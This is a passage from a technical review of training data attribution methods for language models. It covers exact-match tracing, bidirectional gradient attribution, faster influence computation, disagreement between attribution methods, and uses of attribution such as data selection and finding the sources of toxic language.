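Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but beyond 15 tokens its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 30 to 45 points below that of another method, because every renamed variable breaks a match.

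Users may want an explanation for the part of an answer that has the fewest matches in the training data. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), an OLMo model with 32 billion parameters judged moral dilemmas, and OLMoTrace found little verbatim overlap with the training data. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. The last figure is low partly because a decision is much shorter than the reasoning before it. But matches for a one-word verdict would not explain it anyway, because the same word appears in countless documents.

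### Training the model on its own output

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the usual calculation by training the model on its own output and measuring how its loss on each training passage changes. Starting from the finished model, they take ten gradient steps that make the output more likely and, separately, ten that make it less likely. They score each training passage by the absolute difference between its losses under the two altered models.

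The reversal works because the influence formula is symmetrical. Let **g**₀ be the gradient for the output, **g** the gradient for a training passage, and *F* an estimate of curvature that takes the place of the Hessian. A small step of size η on the output moves the parameters by η*F*⁻¹**g**₀ in one direction or the other, so the two losses on the passage differ by about

2η |**g** · *F*⁻¹**g**₀|

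Apart from the constant and the lost sign, this is the usual influence score. The method doesn't have to compute a gradient for each training passage, but it needs two passes through the whole training set for every output, which Berdoz and colleagues concede is impractical for commercial models. Because the sign is lost, a passage that made the output less likely can rank as high as one that supported it.

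They trained small models on Wikipedia abstracts and on books from Project Gutenberg. The table shows how much one training step on the chosen passages changed the probability of the output, in either direction, as a percentage of its original value.

| Passages chosen by | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 10 | Books, top 1 | Books, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1.6 | 8.8 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
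| BM25 | 159.1 | 57.0 | 75.7 | 103.0 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 29.9 | 127.5 | 215.8 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 8.9 | 61.7 | 56.2 |
| Bidirectional method | 133.8 | 77.7 | 98.3 | 355.1 |

The new method did best with ten passages, while a similarity search found the most effective passage in both collections. TrackStar did hardly better than chance, although it had easily beaten BM25 in Chang and colleagues' experiment. Berdoz and colleagues left out the part of its matrix that depends on the questions, but that alone probably doesn't explain the failure, because gradient cosine had done well for Chang and colleagues without such a matrix. The new experiment also used whole generated sentences, far smaller models and a measure that ignores direction. Evidently, an attribution method that succeeds in one setting can't be relied on to work in another.

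They also retrained the model from scratch, which is a more convincing test. For four texts generated by the model trained on books, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages before retraining. The loss on these texts rose most when the bidirectional method had chosen the passages, but four texts are too few for a firm conclusion.

The method can also mark tokens inside a training passage. For a generated sentence about ancient Rome, it highlighted "centered on the city of Rome", which also appears in the output. OLMoTrace could have found the same phrase by exact matching. Berdoz and colleagues say they have not established whether the marked tokens had a causal role.

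### Faster computation and closer checks

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, present a software library that makes gradient-based scores faster to compute. It takes advantage of a property of neural network layers. Let **a**ₜ be a layer's input at token *t* of one text, and **e**ₜ the error signal that the layer receives there during training. Let **a**′ₛ and **e**′ₛ be the same for token *s* of another text. The product of the two texts' gradients for that layer's weights is

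Σₜ Σₛ (**a**ₜ · **a**′ₛ)(**e**ₜ · **e**′ₛ)

The library can compute this without building either gradient, each of which may have billions of entries for a whole model. For each layer, it estimates whether this method or the direct one needs less computation.

The formula also relates similarity to influence in a language model. Two texts get a high score if the model represents some of their tokens alike and needs similar corrections at those tokens. Hanawa and colleagues had found the same two factors in a linear classifier. A search by representations uses only the first factor, so it cannot show whether the model had anything to learn from the text.

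On average, the library processed 3.2 times as much data per second as the fastest alternative, and it ran on models with up to 110 billion parameters. These speed tests scored only 512 sequences at a time, so they don't show that anyone can search the full training set of such a model.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also compared the scores with retraining. They continued training three models on 512 short sequences, then repeated the training 50 times, each time leaving out one sequence and keeping everything else the same. For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, the best method's scores had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the actual changes in loss. This is far better than Basu and colleagues' results for large image networks, partly because repeating the training exactly removed the random variation that had obscured the effect of a single example. But the training lasted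 only 16 steps. The result supports using influence scores for a short stretch of training whose details the developer has recorded, but it is much weaker evidence for using them on documents from months of pretraining.

Other results for fine-tuned models are worse. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily produce a matching change in its behavior, which is a problem better software can't fix.

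### How far the scores agree

Because influence is hard to compute, developers often use a similarity score instead. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, tested whether this substitution works. They compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on five data sets and scored 1,000 documents for each combination.

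Schoenegger and Roth found almost no correlation between rankings based on gradients and rankings based on text embeddings. In an easier test, they used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same type. Across types, it passed 65% only between shared words and text embeddings, which both measure similarity without using the model. The pattern was stable across models.

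They then read the top-ranked documents in 60 comparisons. BM25 often matched standard phrases that recur in the instructions. Gradients and representations were more likely to group examples that call for the same behavior. For instance, refusals of unsafe requests appeared beside statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, although the topics are unrelated. The researchers conclude that shared words may be a weak basis for tracing what a model learned from instructions to specific examples.

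This conclusion fits the earlier results, since shared names help in fact tracing but not in instruction tuning. Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any model without the top-ranked documents, so their study shows that the methods disagree but not which is right. That disagreement is still evidence against the common shortcut of choosing candidates by word search and scoring only those by influence, because the search may discard the influential documents.

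### Whether the gap has closed

The surveys of 2020 and 2021 found far more NLP work on highlighted words than on training examples. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), Nitay Calderon and Roi Reichart report that the number of interpretability papers doubled with the arrival of LLMs, while the mix of approaches within NLP stayed stable over the decade. The main change they describe is a substantial rise in explanations written in ordinary language, which LLMs can produce themselves.

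If the mix was stable, examples were probably still a small share of the field in 2024, but there is no ratio comparable to the 2020 survey's 33 papers to 3. It is also unclear whether newer work on training data attribution should count as example-based explanation. By 2025, there was enough of this work for Junwei Deng and colleagues to write a survey of it alone. Counting all of it would make the gap look much smaller, but much of it has other aims.

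Liu, Zhou and colleagues write that attribution can be used to find faults in models, select training data and estimate the data's value. They demonstrated selection while fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama model, dropping the half of each batch whose gradients agreed least with those of the target task, summarizing conversations. This did not require anyone to read the training examples. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 6.31 to 5.11 on that task.

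Berdoz and colleagues were more concerned with accountability and wanted people to be able to audit where an output came from. Akyürek and colleagues wanted to know where a model had learned a claim and whether the claim was true. Chang and colleagues came closest to explaining outputs to people, since they released a web tool for browsing influential passages. But all these groups evaluated their methods by retrieval, changes in probability or retraining. None tested whether the passages helped anyone understand an answer. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had run that kind of test with nine students and a classifier.

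Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should be judged by how well it guides decisions about pretraining data, but they conclude that "its distinctive utility is explanation". A ranking of documents is useful only for the model it came from, but if developers can work out which property made the influential documents useful, they can look for it in new data. The explanation is for developers, and it concerns the data in general rather than a single answer.

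They report no experiments of their own but illustrate the argument with a 2025 study by Zachary Coalson and colleagues, who used influence scores to find the sources of toxic language in a small model. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues instead discouraged the model from learning particular toxic tokens, about 2% of the total, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

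Someone who had read only the top-ranked documents might have blamed whichever pattern was easiest to see. Matlin and colleagues warn that an understandable pattern in influential data may not be what the model depends on, and that even a successful change to the data doesn't prove the explanation behind it was right. They say their own position would fail if selection rules derived from attribution didn't outperform rules that take less computation to find, when both are tested on new data with the same total computation, including that used to find the rules. Coalson and colleagues' study doesn't settle the matter, because it neither made that comparison nor tested its findings on a different collection of text.
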